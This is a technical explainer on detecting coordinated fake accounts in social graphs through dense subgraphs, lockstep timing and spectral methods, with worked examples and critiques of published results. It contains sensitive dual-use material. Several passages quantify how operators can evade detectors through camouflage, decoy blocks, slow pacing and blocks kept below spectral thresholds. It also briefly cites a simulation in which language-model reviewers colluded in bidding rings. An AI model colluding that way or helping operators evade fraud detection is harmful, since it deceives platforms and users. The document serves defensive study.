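### Column weights and camouflage

Like Ban and Duan's scores for objects, FRAUDAR's edge weights make popular targets count for less:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{1}{\log(d_j+5)},$$

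where $d_j$ is the number of accounts that acted on target $j$. These are column weights, because they depend only on a column total of the matrix. An edge to a post with 50 likes counts 0.25, and an edge to a post with 5,000 likes counts 0.12. A steeper formula such as $1/d_j$ would go too far. Every column would then contribute at most 1 in total, and a post with a single like would contribute as much as one with a thousand.

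Column weights make the score resistant to camouflage. Camouflage adds edges only in other columns, so the totals for the block's own columns stay the same, and so do its edge weights and score. Row weights, which depend on how active each account is, wouldn't provide this resistance. If a controlled account with 16 edges added 180 likes on random posts, the same formula applied to rows would reduce the weight of each of its edges from 0.33 to 0.19, and an operator could keep reducing it by adding more likes.

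Hooi and colleagues proved this for the block's score, but that doesn't guarantee that FRAUDAR will return the block. Although camouflage can't make the operator's block less dense, other blocks may be denser. An operator could even build a denser block as a decoy, using cheap accounts and worthless targets, and a single run might return only the decoy.

A block is also harder to detect when its targets are popular with ordinary users. If 40 controlled accounts like a post that nobody else likes, each edge has a weight of 0.26. If 5,000 ordinary people like it too, the weight falls to 0.12 and the block's score falls by more than half. This helps influence operations more than it helps sellers of fake followers.

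### How many edges a block can hold undetected

The one-half guarantee also limits what FRAUDAR can have missed. If it returns a set with score $\hat g$, no set anywhere in the graph can score more than $2\hat g$. Hooi and colleagues turn this into a limit on edges by assuming that the operator's accounts supply at least a fraction $\lambda$ of the edges to each promoted target. With $m_0$ controlled accounts, a promoted target then has at most $m_0/\lambda$ edges in total, so each of its edges weighs at least $1/\log(m_0/\lambda+5)$. An operator's block with $m_0$ accounts and $n_0$ targets can therefore hold at most

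$$2(m_0+n_0)\,\hat g\,\log\!\left(\frac{m_0}{\lambda}+5\right)$$

edges.

On a graph of TripAdvisor reviews with $\lambda=0.5$, this rules out any block of 50 accounts and 100 to 1,000 products with an edge density of 2% or more. The limit varies a lot between platforms. It was looser for Amazon reviews than for votes among Wikipedia users, even though the Wikipedia graph is denser overall. According to Hooi and colleagues, the density of the densest honest blocks matters most, because a much sparser fraudulent block is unlikely to stand out beside them.

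The formula shows that a block above the limit can't exist in a graph where the best set found scores only $\hat g$. Hooi and colleagues say that FRAUDAR will detect any such block "without fail", which is too strong if detecting means returning the right accounts. By a separate theorem, the set FRAUDAR returns includes at least one fraudulent node if some set of fraudulent nodes scores more than twice as high as every set of honest nodes.

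### When ordinary activity outscores the operator

This theorem applies to the sparse version of the larger example, but peeling fails on the denser one. For simplicity, every edge counts 1.

| Background probability | Edges in the whole graph | Score of the whole graph | Score of the operator's block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | About 20,800 | 1.7 | 11.4 |
| 0.01 | About 200,800 | 16.7 | 11.4 |

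With the sparse background, the densest set of ordinary nodes scores only about 2.3, so the theorem guarantees that peeling will flag at least one controlled account. Peeling should return almost exactly the right block, because a node raises the score only if it adds more edges than the current score. Near the end, an account therefore needs at least 12 edges to the promoted targets to be worth keeping. Controlled accounts have 16 on average, and only about 1 in 100 has fewer than 12, while ordinary accounts almost never have more than one.

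With the denser background, the whole graph scores 16.7, higher than the operator's block at 11.4. Peeling raises the score to about 17.3 by dropping the least active accounts, which leaves all 2,000 targets and over 7,000 accounts. This set probably includes all 50 controlled accounts, which would make recall perfect, but precision is below 1%. Peeling probably comes close to the operator's block later, when few nodes remain, but discards that set because it scores lower. Even a complete block, with all 1,000 edges, would score only 14.3.

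Column weights don't help here. The promoted targets have about 140 accounts each, compared with 100 for the others, so their edges weigh slightly less. With the weights, the operator's block scores 2.3 and the whole graph 3.6, so the gap is proportionally wider than before. The limit on undetected edges doesn't help either, because without weights it allows a block of this size to have about 2,400 edges, when only 1,000 are possible.

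Compared with chance, the operator's block is still far more surprising than the whole graph, which is the set that peeling returns. The block has 800 edges, where about 10 would be expected by chance with a standard deviation of about 3, so it is roughly 250 standard deviations above the expected number. The whole graph has 790 more edges than expected, but its standard deviation is 445, so it is less than two standard deviations above.

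Hooi and colleagues came close to making this comparison. They justify dividing by $|S|$ partly on the grounds that, in a random graph, the standard deviation of a block's edge count grows roughly in proportion to the block's size, as long as its two sides are similar in size. But measuring how many standard deviations a block is above the expected edge count requires subtracting that expected count first, and $g(S)$ doesn't do this. The omission does little harm in a sparse graph, where the expected count is close to zero. In the larger example, it makes the search fail once the background probability is a little above 0.006, at which point an ordinary account acts on about 13 targets.

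Subtracting the expected number of edges would fix the ranking, but it would bring back the penalty for missing edges that makes searching for quasi-bicliques hard in general. If chance gives each edge probability $p$, each present edge would count $1-p$ and each missing edge $-p$. Average-degree density is easy to maximise because it ignores missing edges, but for the same reason it can't distinguish a block that is denser than chance would predict from a large group of active accounts.

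Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, found the same problem in real data. Dense-subgraph methods return a dense set from any input, including pure noise. Across 26 labelled information operations, the search methods found sets significantly denser than expected by chance in nearly every type of activity, even where they failed to recover the operation. A set's density was little help in judging whether it contained the right accounts.

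*CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a conference in which language models acted as 140 reviewers, each bidding on 20 of 100 papers. Some colluded in rings of two or three to get assigned each other's work. FRAUDAR caught most of the colluders but flagged about 70% of all reviewers. Its score was unlikely to single out such small rings. Three reviewers who each bid on the other two's papers make six edges among six nodes, a density of 1 edge per node. The whole graph would have a density of 2.9 even if only a quarter of all bids were positive.

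### Tests on Amazon and Twitter

Hooi and colleagues tested FRAUDAR by adding blocks of fake reviews, each with 200 fraudulent users and 200 products, to a graph of real Amazon reviews with 2,000 users, 2,000 products and an edge density of 0.0006. In one version, the fake users had no camouflage. In two others, the fake users also posted as many camouflage reviews as fraudulent ones, either on random products or mainly on popular ones. In the fourth, the fraudsters took over existing users' accounts, whose real reviews served as camouflage.

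FRAUDAR's F1 for finding the fake users was above 0.95 in all four versions once the block's edge density reached 0.04. At that density, a fake user reviews about 8 of the 200 products, and two fake users share only 0.3 products on average. SpokEn, a spectral method, reached its best F1 of 0.9 only at densities above 0.06 and without camouflage. Camouflage aimed at popular products made sparse blocks easier for FRAUDAR to find, because the fake users and those few products together formed a denser set. Adding reviews of the promoted products by honest users, at half the block's density, made little difference.

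The results are impressive, but the background was very sparse. The original graph has about 2,400 edges and a score of 0.6, while a block with an edge density of 0.04 scores 4. The test therefore resembles the easy version of the larger example. It shows that FRAUDAR works well despite camouflage, but not how well it would work on a platform where ordinary users are very active.

The second test used a Twitter graph from July 2009 with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. FRAUDAR returned a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed. The block contained 68% of the possible follows between the two groups, or nearly 12 million. If follows were spread evenly across Twitter, a block of that size would contain about 15 follows.

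A block like that isn't due to chance, but it could still be innocent. Hooi and colleagues therefore drew 125 followers and 125 followees from the block at random and mixed them with two control groups of 100 accounts from outside it. One group was random, and the other had follower counts similar to those in the block. The labellers didn't know which group an account came from. They looked for links to malware or scams and for obvious bot behaviour, and they also counted accounts that had since been deleted or suspended.

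| Group | Fraudulent, deleted or suspended |
|---|---|
| Followers in the block | 57% |
| Followees in the block | 40% |
| Control group with similar follower counts | 25% |
| Random control group | 12% |

The labellers used profiles and tweets while FRAUDAR used only follows, so the two sources of evidence are largely separate. Among accounts in the block whose tweets were still visible, 62% of the followers and 42% of the followees had also tweeted links to TweepMe or TweeterGetter, two services that sold followers. In the control groups, TweepMe never appeared and TweeterGetter hardly ever did.

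The other 43% of the followers and 60% of the followees had no label. Some may have been fake accounts that looked normal, since a convincing profile is part of what a seller of followers provides. Others may have been ordinary people whom the fake accounts followed, or who followed back. The experiment can't separate these groups, so precision could be higher than 57%. It could also be lower, because people delete accounts for many reasons, and a quarter of the accounts with similar follower counts got the same label. With samples this small, each figure could be off by around nine percentage points. Given that margin, the difference between followees and the matched control group is real but modest, while the difference for followers is clear.

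The adverts also leave it unclear who controlled the accounts, since someone who tweeted a link to TweepMe might have been a customer with a real account rather than one of the service's fake followers. The block is good evidence that many accounts used the same services, but it doesn't show that one operator ran them, and nothing about it suggests AI. It is also very little help in estimating recall. Even 12% of all Twitter accounts would be about 5 million, hundreds of times as many as the block contains, though most of those probably had nothing to do with selling followers.

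### Faster and more local searches

Recent work has mostly made peeling faster. *Dupin* (2025) describes a system that peels graphs with billions of edges in parallel, and reports lower delays and higher accuracy than existing fraud detection systems. *Sparsification Framework for Directed Densest Subgraph* (2026) shows that peeling a suitable sample of the edges works nearly as well as peeling them all, and with high probability finds a block almost half as dense as the densest one. Density here is the number of edges divided by $\sqrt{|S||T|}$, where $S$ and $T$ are the two sides of the block.

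*Constant-Factor Local Approximation for Bipartite Densest Subgraph* (Kapralov, Łącki and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measure to search around one suspected account without reading the whole graph. For a target block with at most $k$ nodes on each side, the algorithm looks up about $k^4$ neighbours, however large the platform is. The starting account must have at least half as many edges into the block as the average account there, and the same must hold for the block's other nodes. The algorithm then finds a set whose density is at least a fixed fraction of the block's. Unlike earlier guarantees, this one doesn't weaken as the accounts add camouflage.

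However, the fixed fraction is only about 3% with a typical setting. The operator's block has a density of $800/\sqrt{1000}$, or 25.3, by this measure, so the guaranteed density is lower than that of a single edge. A search may do much better in practice, but the theorem alone gives no useful guarantee for a block this size. Kapralov and colleagues also note that the result needn't overlap with the target block. One post with 640 likes is as dense as the operator's block by this measure, so it would be an acceptable answer. Hooi and colleagues considered dividing by $\sqrt{|S||T|}$ but rejected it for this reason.

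### Adding ratings, time and further dimensions

FRAUDAR tends to return too many nodes when a fraudulent block sits beside a natural one. Liu, Hooi and Faloutsos demonstrated this in *Fraud Detection using Graph Topology and Temporal Spikes* with a synthetic graph that contained a fraudulent block of 500 accounts by 500 targets and a natural community with a dense core. FRAUDAR returned a block of 1,120 by 1,472, while their method, HoloScope, returned exactly the fraudulent block.

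HoloScope changes the weights as it peels. It computes the share $\alpha$ of each target's edges that come from the remaining accounts $A$, and gives the target a weight of $b^{\alpha-1}$, with $b=32$ in most experiments. A target that gets all its edges from $A$ has weight 1, and one that gets half has weight 0.18. Popular posts that get most of their likes from outside $A$ therefore count for little.

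This contrast alone doesn't solve the problem of a busy background. In the denser version of the larger example, all 10,000 accounts would score 16.7 by HoloScope's formula, while the operator's 50 accounts would score about 0.9. In practice this comparison doesn't arise, because HoloScope peels only within smaller groups of candidates that a spectral method picks out first.

HoloScope can also use ratings and timestamps. It counts a target as more suspicious if the suspected accounts' ratings differ from everyone else's, or if their actions cluster in bursts. It also looks for the sharp drop in activity after an operator finishes a job. To avoid both the burst and the drop, an operator has to build up activity and wind it down at a normal pace. Liu and colleagues show that the time this takes grows with the square root of the number of actions, so four times as many fake reviews take at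 least twice as long.

In tests with fake reviews planted on BeerAdvocate, a beer review site, HoloScope kept its F1 above 0.9 at edge densities as low as 0.033, while the best competing methods that used the same information needed a density of 0.5 to do the same. On data from the Chinese microblogging site Sina Weibo, it found 3,781 users whose accounts had since disappeared, compared with 1,963 for the next-best method. Liu and colleagues checked only users that at least one of the tested methods had flagged, so the comparison doesn't cover accounts that every method missed.

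Those competing methods work on tensors, which are tables with more than two dimensions. A tensor might record the day and star rating of each action as well as the account and target. M-Zoom and D-Cube search tensors for dense blocks, called dense subtensors, using versions of average-degree density. The extra dimensions can separate groups that overlap in the account–target graph, but a busy background can still outscore a small block. Suppose the denser version of the larger example covers 30 days and all 800 of the operator's actions fall on one of them. If each day counts as another node, the whole tensor scores $200{,}790/12{,}030$, still 16.7, and the operator's block scores $800/71$, or 11.3.

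A third tensor method, CrossSpot, scores each block by how unlikely it would be under a model of normal behaviour. On the Weibo data, it flagged over 500,000 users, with an F1 below 0.015. The score is only as reliable as the model, and real activity is much less even than simple random models assume.

The timestamps in the 30-day example still contain strong evidence. An ordinary target gets three or four actions a day, while each promoted target gets about 40 extra on the day of the operation, from nearly the same accounts each time.

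## Searching for accounts that act together in time

Two popular pages can have thousands of fans in common, but few of those fans will have liked both pages within the same hours. If the ordinary accounts in the denser version of the larger example spread their actions evenly over 30 days, two of them will act on the same target within an hour of each other about 0.0006 times on average. Two controlled accounts will still match about 13 times if the operator finishes with each target within an hour. Using timestamps therefore raises the ratio of overlap between controlled accounts to overlap between ordinary ones from about 65 to over 20,000.

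### CopyCatch's definition of lockstep

Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *CopyCatch*, used this to detect fake Likes on Facebook pages. Each account can like a page only once, so raising a page's count takes many accounts, which operators then reuse on other pages. CopyCatch looks for lockstep behaviour, which it defines as an $[n,m,\Delta t]$-temporally coherent bipartite core. This is a set of accounts and a set of pages that meet three conditions:

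1. There are at least $n$ accounts and at least $m$ pages.
2. Every account liked every page.
3. Each page $j$ has a time $t_j$ such that every account liked the page within $\Delta t$ of it.

The first two conditions describe a biclique, and the third adds timing. Because each page has its own $t_j$, accounts that like one page together in January and another in July are still in lockstep. If a detector used a single window for the whole block, an operator could wait until earlier likes fell outside the window and no longer counted.

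To allow for noise, a second definition requires each account to match only a fraction $\rho$ of the pages. CopyCatch fixes the number of pages at $m$ and looks for the pages $P'$ and time centres $c$ that maximise

$$\sum_i q_i,\qquad q_i=\begin{cases}\sigma_i & \text{if }\sigma_i\ge\rho m\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the number of pages in $P'$ that account $i$ liked within $\Delta t$ of the page's centre. Accounts that match too few pages add nothing and cost nothing. Since finding large bicliques is NP-complete, CopyCatch doesn't look for the best answer directly. It starts somewhere and alternates between improving the time centres and improving the set of pages.

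### One update, worked through

The table adds times to the first four posts of the toy example, in hours since the start of the week.

| Account | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (controlled) | 10 | 34 | 57 | 80 |
| B (controlled) | 11 | 35 | 59 | 81 |
| C (controlled) | 9 | 33 | 58 | 83 |
| D (controlled) | 10 | 36 | – | 84 |
| E (controlled) | 12 | – | 59 | 84 |
| F (ordinary) | 11 | 52 | 90 | 130 |
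| G (ordinary) | – | – | 75 | – |
| H (ordinary) | – | – | – | 101 |

Let $\Delta t$ be 2 hours and $\rho$ be 0.75, so an account must match at least three of the four posts. Suppose the current centres are 10, 34, 58 and 80. The window for post 4 runs from 78 to 82 and misses C, D and E. A and B match four posts each and C matches three, but D and E match only two and don't count, so the objective is $4+4+3=11$.

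To update the centre for post 4, CopyCatch temporarily widens that window, here to twice its width, so all five controlled accounts now qualify. The algorithm then sorts their times and finds the best four-hour span, 80 to 84. The new centre is 82, and the objective rises to $4+4+4+3+3=18$.

F matches the group's timing only on post 1, so CopyCatch leaves F out, even though F couldn't be distinguished from A by density alone. Timing wouldn't help if F had notifications on and liked each post as soon as the others did.

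In the other kind of update, CopyCatch replaces page $j$ with page $j'$ only if $j'$ matches every account in the group that $j$ matched, and at least one more. If all five controlled accounts had also liked a seventh post together, that post would replace post 2, which E skipped, and the objective would rise to 19.

### Why the search stops, and where

The objective can take only finitely many values, so if no update ever lowers it, the search must eventually stop improving. Swapping pages never lowers it, because no account loses a match. Beutel and colleagues argue that moving a centre never lowers it either, but their proof has a gap when $\rho<1$. Their rule weights each account by its number of matches and picks the span with the highest total weight. Suppose the window for post 4 can hold either C or D, but not both, and currently holds D. C has a weight of 4 and D has 3, so the rule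 moves the window to C. C already qualified through the other posts and gains only one match, while D drops below the three matches needed to qualify and no longer contributes anything, so their joint contribution falls from 6 to 4.

To fix this, the rule can weight each account by what the match would add to the objective, which is 1 for C and 3 for D. Then no move can lower the total.

Even then, the search reaches only a local optimum. Each step moves one window or swaps one page, so the search can't reach a better block that requires several changes at once, some of which would lose matches at first. The result depends on the starting point, so CopyCatch starts from many randomly chosen Likes in parallel. This also helps it find different attacks that may be under way at the same time. The version that Facebook ran on its own data replaces the careful updates with averages and isn't guaranteed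 to converge, but in a test on 3.3 billion Likes it settled within a few rounds.

### How much an attacker can still do

Beutel and colleagues illustrate the limits on an attacker with $n=20$ accounts, $m=5$ pages and a one-week window. (Facebook kept its real settings secret.) Suppose an operator has 1,000 accounts and wants to promote 100 pages, which makes 100,000 possible Likes. A greedy operator uses all 1,000 accounts on each of the first four pages, since five pages are needed to trigger detection. From then on, only 19 accounts can safely like each page in any week. The total that the operator can add at once is

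$$4\times1{,}000+96\times19=5{,}824.$$

After that, each of the other 96 pages can gain at most 19 Likes a week, or about three a day. At that rate, a page would take about a year to reach 1,000 Likes.

A cleverer operator could do much better than this. Finding the most Likes that can avoid a complete 20-by-5 block is an instance of the Zarankiewicz problem, which Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951. The problem is to find the most edges a bipartite graph can have without containing a biclique of a given size. No general formula is known. Conlon (2020), in *Some remarks on the Zarankiewicz problem*, showed that a classical upper bound has the right order of magnitude for a broad range of sizes, but exact values are hard to find even for tiny graphs. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used language models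 to evolve search programs and settled three new cases. In one, they found that 11 accounts and 21 targets can have at most 116 edges without a 3-by-3 biclique. *Exact Zarankiewicz Values On Two Finite Frontier Slices* (2026) settled the 13-by-22 case, which earlier work had narrowed only to between 137 and 140.

Upper bounds are easier to find. *Improved upper bounds on Zarankiewicz numbers* (Davies, Gill and Horsley, 2024) describes a general one, due to Roman, that comes from counting. An account that likes $d$ pages likes $\binom{d}{5}$ sets of five. Without a 20-by-5 biclique, at most 19 accounts can like all five pages in any one set, so the number of sets liked, summed over all accounts, is at most $19\binom{100}{5}$, or about 1.43 billion. The operator gets the most Likes within this limit by spreading them evenly across accounts, which allows about 46 per account and about 46,400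 in total, eight times what the greedy attack achieves.

Beutel and colleagues conclude that finding the best attack is very hard, but an operator doesn't need the best one. Suppose each account simply likes each page with probability 0.3. That gives about 30,000 Likes, and the expected number of 20-by-5 bicliques among them is

$$\binom{1000}{20}\binom{100}{5}\,0.3^{100}\approx0.001.$$

So five times the greedy total of Likes would almost certainly go undetected, even if they all arrived in the same second. Detection improves considerably when the search tolerates missing edges. If matching four of the five pages is enough, a probability of 0.3 would get the operator caught at once. The operator could safely use a probability of up to about 0.15, which still allows some 15,000 Likes.

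The operator has to guess the secret settings, and spreading Likes at random leaves other evidence. The 1,000 accounts and 100 pages would form a block with an average-degree density of about 27, which FRAUDAR should find easily against a sparse background.

### CopyCatch at Facebook

Facebook was running CopyCatch regularly by 2013. To see whether it was missing attacks, Beutel and colleagues ran it 20 times on the 3.3 billion Likes, each time from 1,000 random starting points. After the eleventh run, only 13% of the accounts caught in an average run were new. This suggests that the runs had found most of the groups CopyCatch could detect, though not necessarily most of the fake Likes.

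They also planted 20 attacks in a synthetic graph with 410 million edges, using thresholds of 50 accounts and 25 pages and $\rho=0.9$. One run from 5,000 starting points caught nearly all the attackers when the attacks were large (up to 1,000 accounts by 500 pages), but missed many when the attacks were only just big enough to meet the thresholds. None of the accounts it caught were innocent, but the synthetic graph didn't include innocent users acting together, as they do in fan campaigns.

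To check whether the method caught innocent users on real data, Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters from February 2013 and found deceit behind all of them. With a sample this small, up to about 13% of all clusters could still be mistakes. The staff judged whole clusters, so the result doesn't give a false-positive rate for individual accounts.

Fake accounts explained only 5 of the 22 clusters. Malicious browser extensions caused 13, and the rest involved other malware, stolen passwords or tricking users. In most clusters, many of the accounts probably belonged to real people who didn't know their accounts were liking pages. CopyCatch correctly detected that these accounts were acting together, but their owners lost some of their recent Likes and couldn't like anything for a month.

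### SynchroTrap

CopyCatch relies on the fact that an account can like a page only once. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, wanted to cover actions that accounts repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. Their system, SynchroTrap, compares accounts in pairs:

1. Record each action as an account, a time and an object. The object can be a target, such as a page, or a resource, such as an IP address.
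2. Count two accounts' actions as a match if they involve the same object and are at most $T_{\text{sim}}$ apart.
3. Compute the pair's similarity over a longer period, such as a week. If the accounts took $a$ and $b$ actions and $k$ of them match, the similarity is

$$\frac{k}{a+b-k}.$$

4. Link every pair whose similarity is above a threshold. Accounts connected by a chain of links form a cluster.
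5. Discard small clusters. Facebook's security team set the minimum at 200 accounts.

If $T_{\text{sim}}$ is 2 hours and we count only the four posts in the table, A and B have a similarity of 1. Every pair of the operator's five accounts scores at least 0.4, while F scores at most 0.17 with any of them. A threshold of 0.3 would therefore pick out exactly those five if the minimum group size allowed a group that small.

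Camouflage is more of a problem for SynchroTrap than for CopyCatch, which ignores Likes on other pages. If A and B each also took 40 unrelated actions, their similarity would fall from 1 to 0.05. For repeated actions, SynchroTrap can avoid this by comparing what two accounts do at a single IP address. For page likes, app installs and Instagram follows, it used the overall similarity, which unrelated actions lower.

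SynchroTrap compares only accounts that share an object, because comparing every pair would be impossible at Facebook's scale. It makes these comparisons daily and adds up the results each week. In August 2013 it detected over two million accounts in 1,156 campaigns.

| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page likes | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
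| App installs | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logins | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

About 1.9 million of these accounts were new to Facebook's security team, although app installs and photo uploads had no earlier detector to compare with. Facebook's security staff produced the precision figures by inspecting random samples of the accounts. Cao and colleagues don't give the sample sizes, and at least one may have been small. They report that 28.6% of the reviewed app-install accounts were fake, 42.9% had malware, 21.4% had fallen for social engineering and 7.1% were something else, which exactly matches 4, 6, 3 and 1 out of 14.

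Even at 99% precision, about 7,300 of the accounts caught for page likes would be innocent. More than 600 million people used Facebook daily, so the false-positive rate was probably very low. Nobody measured recall because the total number of malicious accounts was unknown.

Cao and colleagues also derive a limit on how many accounts can act on one object undetected, and they say it holds even if an attacker has unlimited accounts. If the detection period contains $w$ matching windows, the limit is $\binom{w}{\lfloor w/2\rfloor}$. With their example of one-hour windows in a one-week period, the limit is about $2\times10^{49}$ accounts, which is too high to constrain any attacker in practice.

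### Choosing the window

A short window excludes more coincidences but is easier to evade. The next table continues the 30-day version of the larger example. It shows how many matches to expect between two accounts if the operator spreads the actions on each target evenly over an hour, a day or a week.

| Longest gap that counts as a match | Two ordinary accounts | Controlled, over an hour | Controlled, over a day | Controlled, over a week |
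|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0006 | 13 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 1 day | 0.013 | 13 | 13 | 3.4 |
| 1 week | 0.08 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The window has to be short compared with how long a target normally attracts attention. If ordinary users act at random times, their accounts hardly ever match, even with a one-week window. But if a post gets most of its likes on its first day, even a one-day window excludes almost nobody, and timing adds very little to the account–target graph. A page that gains fans over years allows a much longer window than a post that people forget within days.

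SynchroTrap's matching window was between minutes and a few hours. Cao and colleagues don't disclose the exact value, but they recommend adjusting it according to the false positives it produces. A longer window also takes more computing time because there are more pairs to compare. Operators also have limited time, because customers often want a set number of likes or followers by a deadline. Some statistical tests avoid a fixed window.

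### Like farms that took their time

*Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 13 empty Facebook pages, set up in March 2014 with a description asking people not to like them. The researchers advertised five through Facebook and paid four like farms, which are services that sell Likes, to promote the other eight. Two of the farm orders never arrived. Three farms delivered their Likes in bursts of about two hours. The fourth, BoostLikes, charged \$190 for 1,000 American Likes and delivered 621 at a steady pace over about two weeks, much as Facebook's own adverts did.

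A month later, Facebook had terminated one account from BoostLikes, the slow farm, and 9, 20 and 44 from the other farms. Even the others had lost fewer than 3% of their accounts. These counts don't show how many accounts Facebook had detected, because CopyCatch removed Likes without closing accounts.

Ikram and colleagues then tested how well a graph-clustering algorithm could separate each farm's accounts from a sample of ordinary ones. Precision was 47% for BoostLikes and between 86% and 98% for the other farms. The algorithm found every BoostLikes account, for a recall of 100%, but it also put 588 of the 606 ordinary accounts in the same cluster. The researchers attribute this to BoostLikes accounts liking popular pages, such as the one for SpongeBob SquarePants, to look normal.

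The study presents this as evidence that CopyCatch and SynchroTrap fail against stealthy farms, but it didn't test either of them. It used a generic algorithm that divided all accounts into two clusters and didn't use the times of Likes. BoostLikes also wasn't especially slow by CopyCatch's standards. It delivered about 40 Likes a day to a single page, more than ten times the rate that Beutel and colleagues' example settings would allow a greedy operator once the first four pages were done. Light use of each account may have protected the farm more. The median BoostLikes account had liked 63 pages, compared with 34 for ordinary users and typically between 1,200 and 1,800 for the other farms' accounts. If BoostLikes rarely used the same 20 accounts together on five pages, CopyCatch would have had nothing to find, however quickly the Likes arrived.

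The 2017 study still described CopyCatch and SynchroTrap as deployed at Facebook. It is the latest of these descriptions of the company's methods, and it doesn't show whether Meta still uses either system. The published results are best read as a record of what worked between 2013 and 2015 against operators who mostly sold Likes and followers in bulk.

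## Spectral methods and account-similarity networks

In the denser version of the larger example, peeling returned thousands of ordinary accounts because the whole graph has more edges per node than the operator's block. Timestamps would expose the block, but spectral methods can find it without them. They treat the account–target matrix as a sum of simple patterns, and a large enough block appears as one of these patterns.

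### How a block shows up in the matrix

To find the strongest pattern, a computer can pass scores back and forth between accounts and targets:

1. Give every account a starting score, such as 1.
2. Give each target the sum of the scores of the accounts that acted on it.
3. Give each account the sum of its targets' scores.
4. Scale the account scores down so that they don't grow forever, and repeat from step 2 until their proportions settle.

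The final scores are the leading singular vectors of the matrix, one for accounts and one for targets. Once the scores settle, each round multiplies the account scores by a fixed factor before scaling. The square root of that factor is the leading singular value, which measures the pattern's strength. Subtracting the pattern from the matrix and repeating the process gives the next strongest pattern, and the full list is the singular value decomposition (SVD).

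In a complete block of $a$ accounts and $b$ targets, if each account starts with a score of 1, one round gives each target a score of $a$ and then each account a score of $ab$. The singular value is the square root of that factor, $\sqrt{ab}$. Shah, Beutel and colleagues prove this in *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox* (2014) and show that the value is about $p\sqrt{ab}$ if only a random fraction $p$ of the edges is present. For the operator's block, that is $0.8\times\sqrt{50\times20}$, or about 25.

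Random background activity also produces patterns. Their singular values reach up to about

$$\sqrt{0.01\times0.99}\,\left(\sqrt{10{,}000}+\sqrt{2{,}000}\right)\approx14.4,$$

so the block stands out clearly. The only stronger pattern, with a value of about 45, reflects the general level of activity and gives all accounts similar scores. In the next pattern, a typical controlled account scores about 0.13 and a typical ordinary one about 0.004, which separates the two groups almost perfectly.

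As with peeling, the first pattern the SVD finds is that of the whole graph. But the SVD subtracts this pattern before looking for the next, which is roughly like subtracting the edges expected by chance. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (2011) proves that there is a sharp threshold below which the SVD can't separate a hidden pattern from the noise.

*Inferring Strange Behavior from Connectivity Pattern in Social Networks* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues) shows how lockstep groups look when an analyst plots accounts by their scores in two patterns. Without coordination, the accounts form a cloud around the origin. A separate block forms a straight line out from the origin, and camouflage tilts the line. Groups with partly overlapping targets form round clumps.

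On Tencent Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site with 117 million users, one such line led to 83,208 accounts and the 30 accounts they followed, with 81% of the possible edges present. Clumps led to three overlapping blocks, each with about 90% of its possible edges, although the block combining all three had only 43%. Across all these groups, 10,787 accounts had usernames like "a27217" and gave 1 January as their birthday. A script probably created them, which is evidence of common control but not of AI operation.

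Spectral scores, like the density measures, can't rule out coordination by F, the ordinary supporter in the toy matrix. F's score in the leading pattern is even higher than A's.

### Blocks too small for the leading patterns

Computing every singular value of a huge matrix takes too long, so detectors usually compute only the largest ones, fewer than 100. An operator can hide a block by keeping its singular value below the smallest one computed. Shah and colleagues calculated how large a block can be and still escape a detector that computes 50.

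| Graph | 50th singular value | Complete block that stays below it |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter follows | 960.1 | 960 accounts following 960 others |
| Amazon reviews | 141.6 | 140 accounts reviewing 140 products |
| Votes for Wikipedia administrators | 17.5 | 17 accounts voting in 17 elections |

These blocks are large enough to matter, since the average Amazon product in the data had 12.5 reviews and 31% of the Wikipedia elections had 17 votes or fewer. On Twitter, an operator could give ten customers 92,000 followers each. The block in the larger example, with a value of 25, would be far too small to notice on Twitter.

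Spreading the work over more accounts weakens the pattern further, but the operator has to buy the extra accounts. If each of $c$ targets needs $s$ actions and the operator has $f$ accounts, the singular value is about $s\sqrt{c/f}$. For 40 actions on each of 20 posts, the value is 28 with 40 accounts, 25 with 50 and 13 with 200.

The fBox algorithm looks for accounts whose edges the leading patterns capture poorly. An account's number of edges equals the sum, over all patterns in the full SVD, of its squared score times the pattern's squared singular value. The same sum over only the leading patterns is smaller and is called the reconstructed degree. For someone who follows celebrities, the reconstructed degree is a large part of the number of edges, but for an account that follows only a small seller's customers, it is close to zero. Among accounts with the same number of edges, fBox flags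 those with the lowest reconstructed degrees, for example the bottom 1%.

Shah and colleagues tested fBox on Twitter by labelling 1,400 accounts, half of them flagged and half not. When fBox flagged the bottom 1% or less, its precision was at least 93%, though some of the labelling rules were subjective, such as whether an account followed many others that looked suspicious. In a separate sample, 347 of the 1,133 flagged accounts (31%) had either been suspended by Twitter or posted links that Google had flagged as unsafe, compared with 6% of the whole sample. Shah and colleagues conclude that Twitter missed the rest, but some of those could be ordinary people with unusual interests.

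fBox did find accounts that spectral detection missed. It flagged about 150,000 on Twitter, and none of them were among the 8,211 flagged by the spectral method SpokEn. However, fBox flags a fixed percentage of accounts even if none are coordinated, and it doesn't show which of them belong together.

### Accounts whose targets look alike

Another way to find small groups is to check whether an account's targets resemble each other. People who buy followers from the same seller often end up with similar follower counts and few well-connected followers. *CatchSync* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2014) places every target on a grid according to its number of followers and its score in the leading singular vector. It then computes two numbers for each account:

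- Synchronicity is the chance that two of the account's targets, drawn at random with replacement, fall in the same grid cell.
- Normality is the chance that one of its targets falls in the same cell as a node drawn from the whole graph.

If all of an account's targets are in one cell that contains 0.1% of all nodes, its synchronicity is 1 and its normality is 0.001. If an account has half its targets in one cell and a quarter in each of two others, its synchronicity is 0.375.

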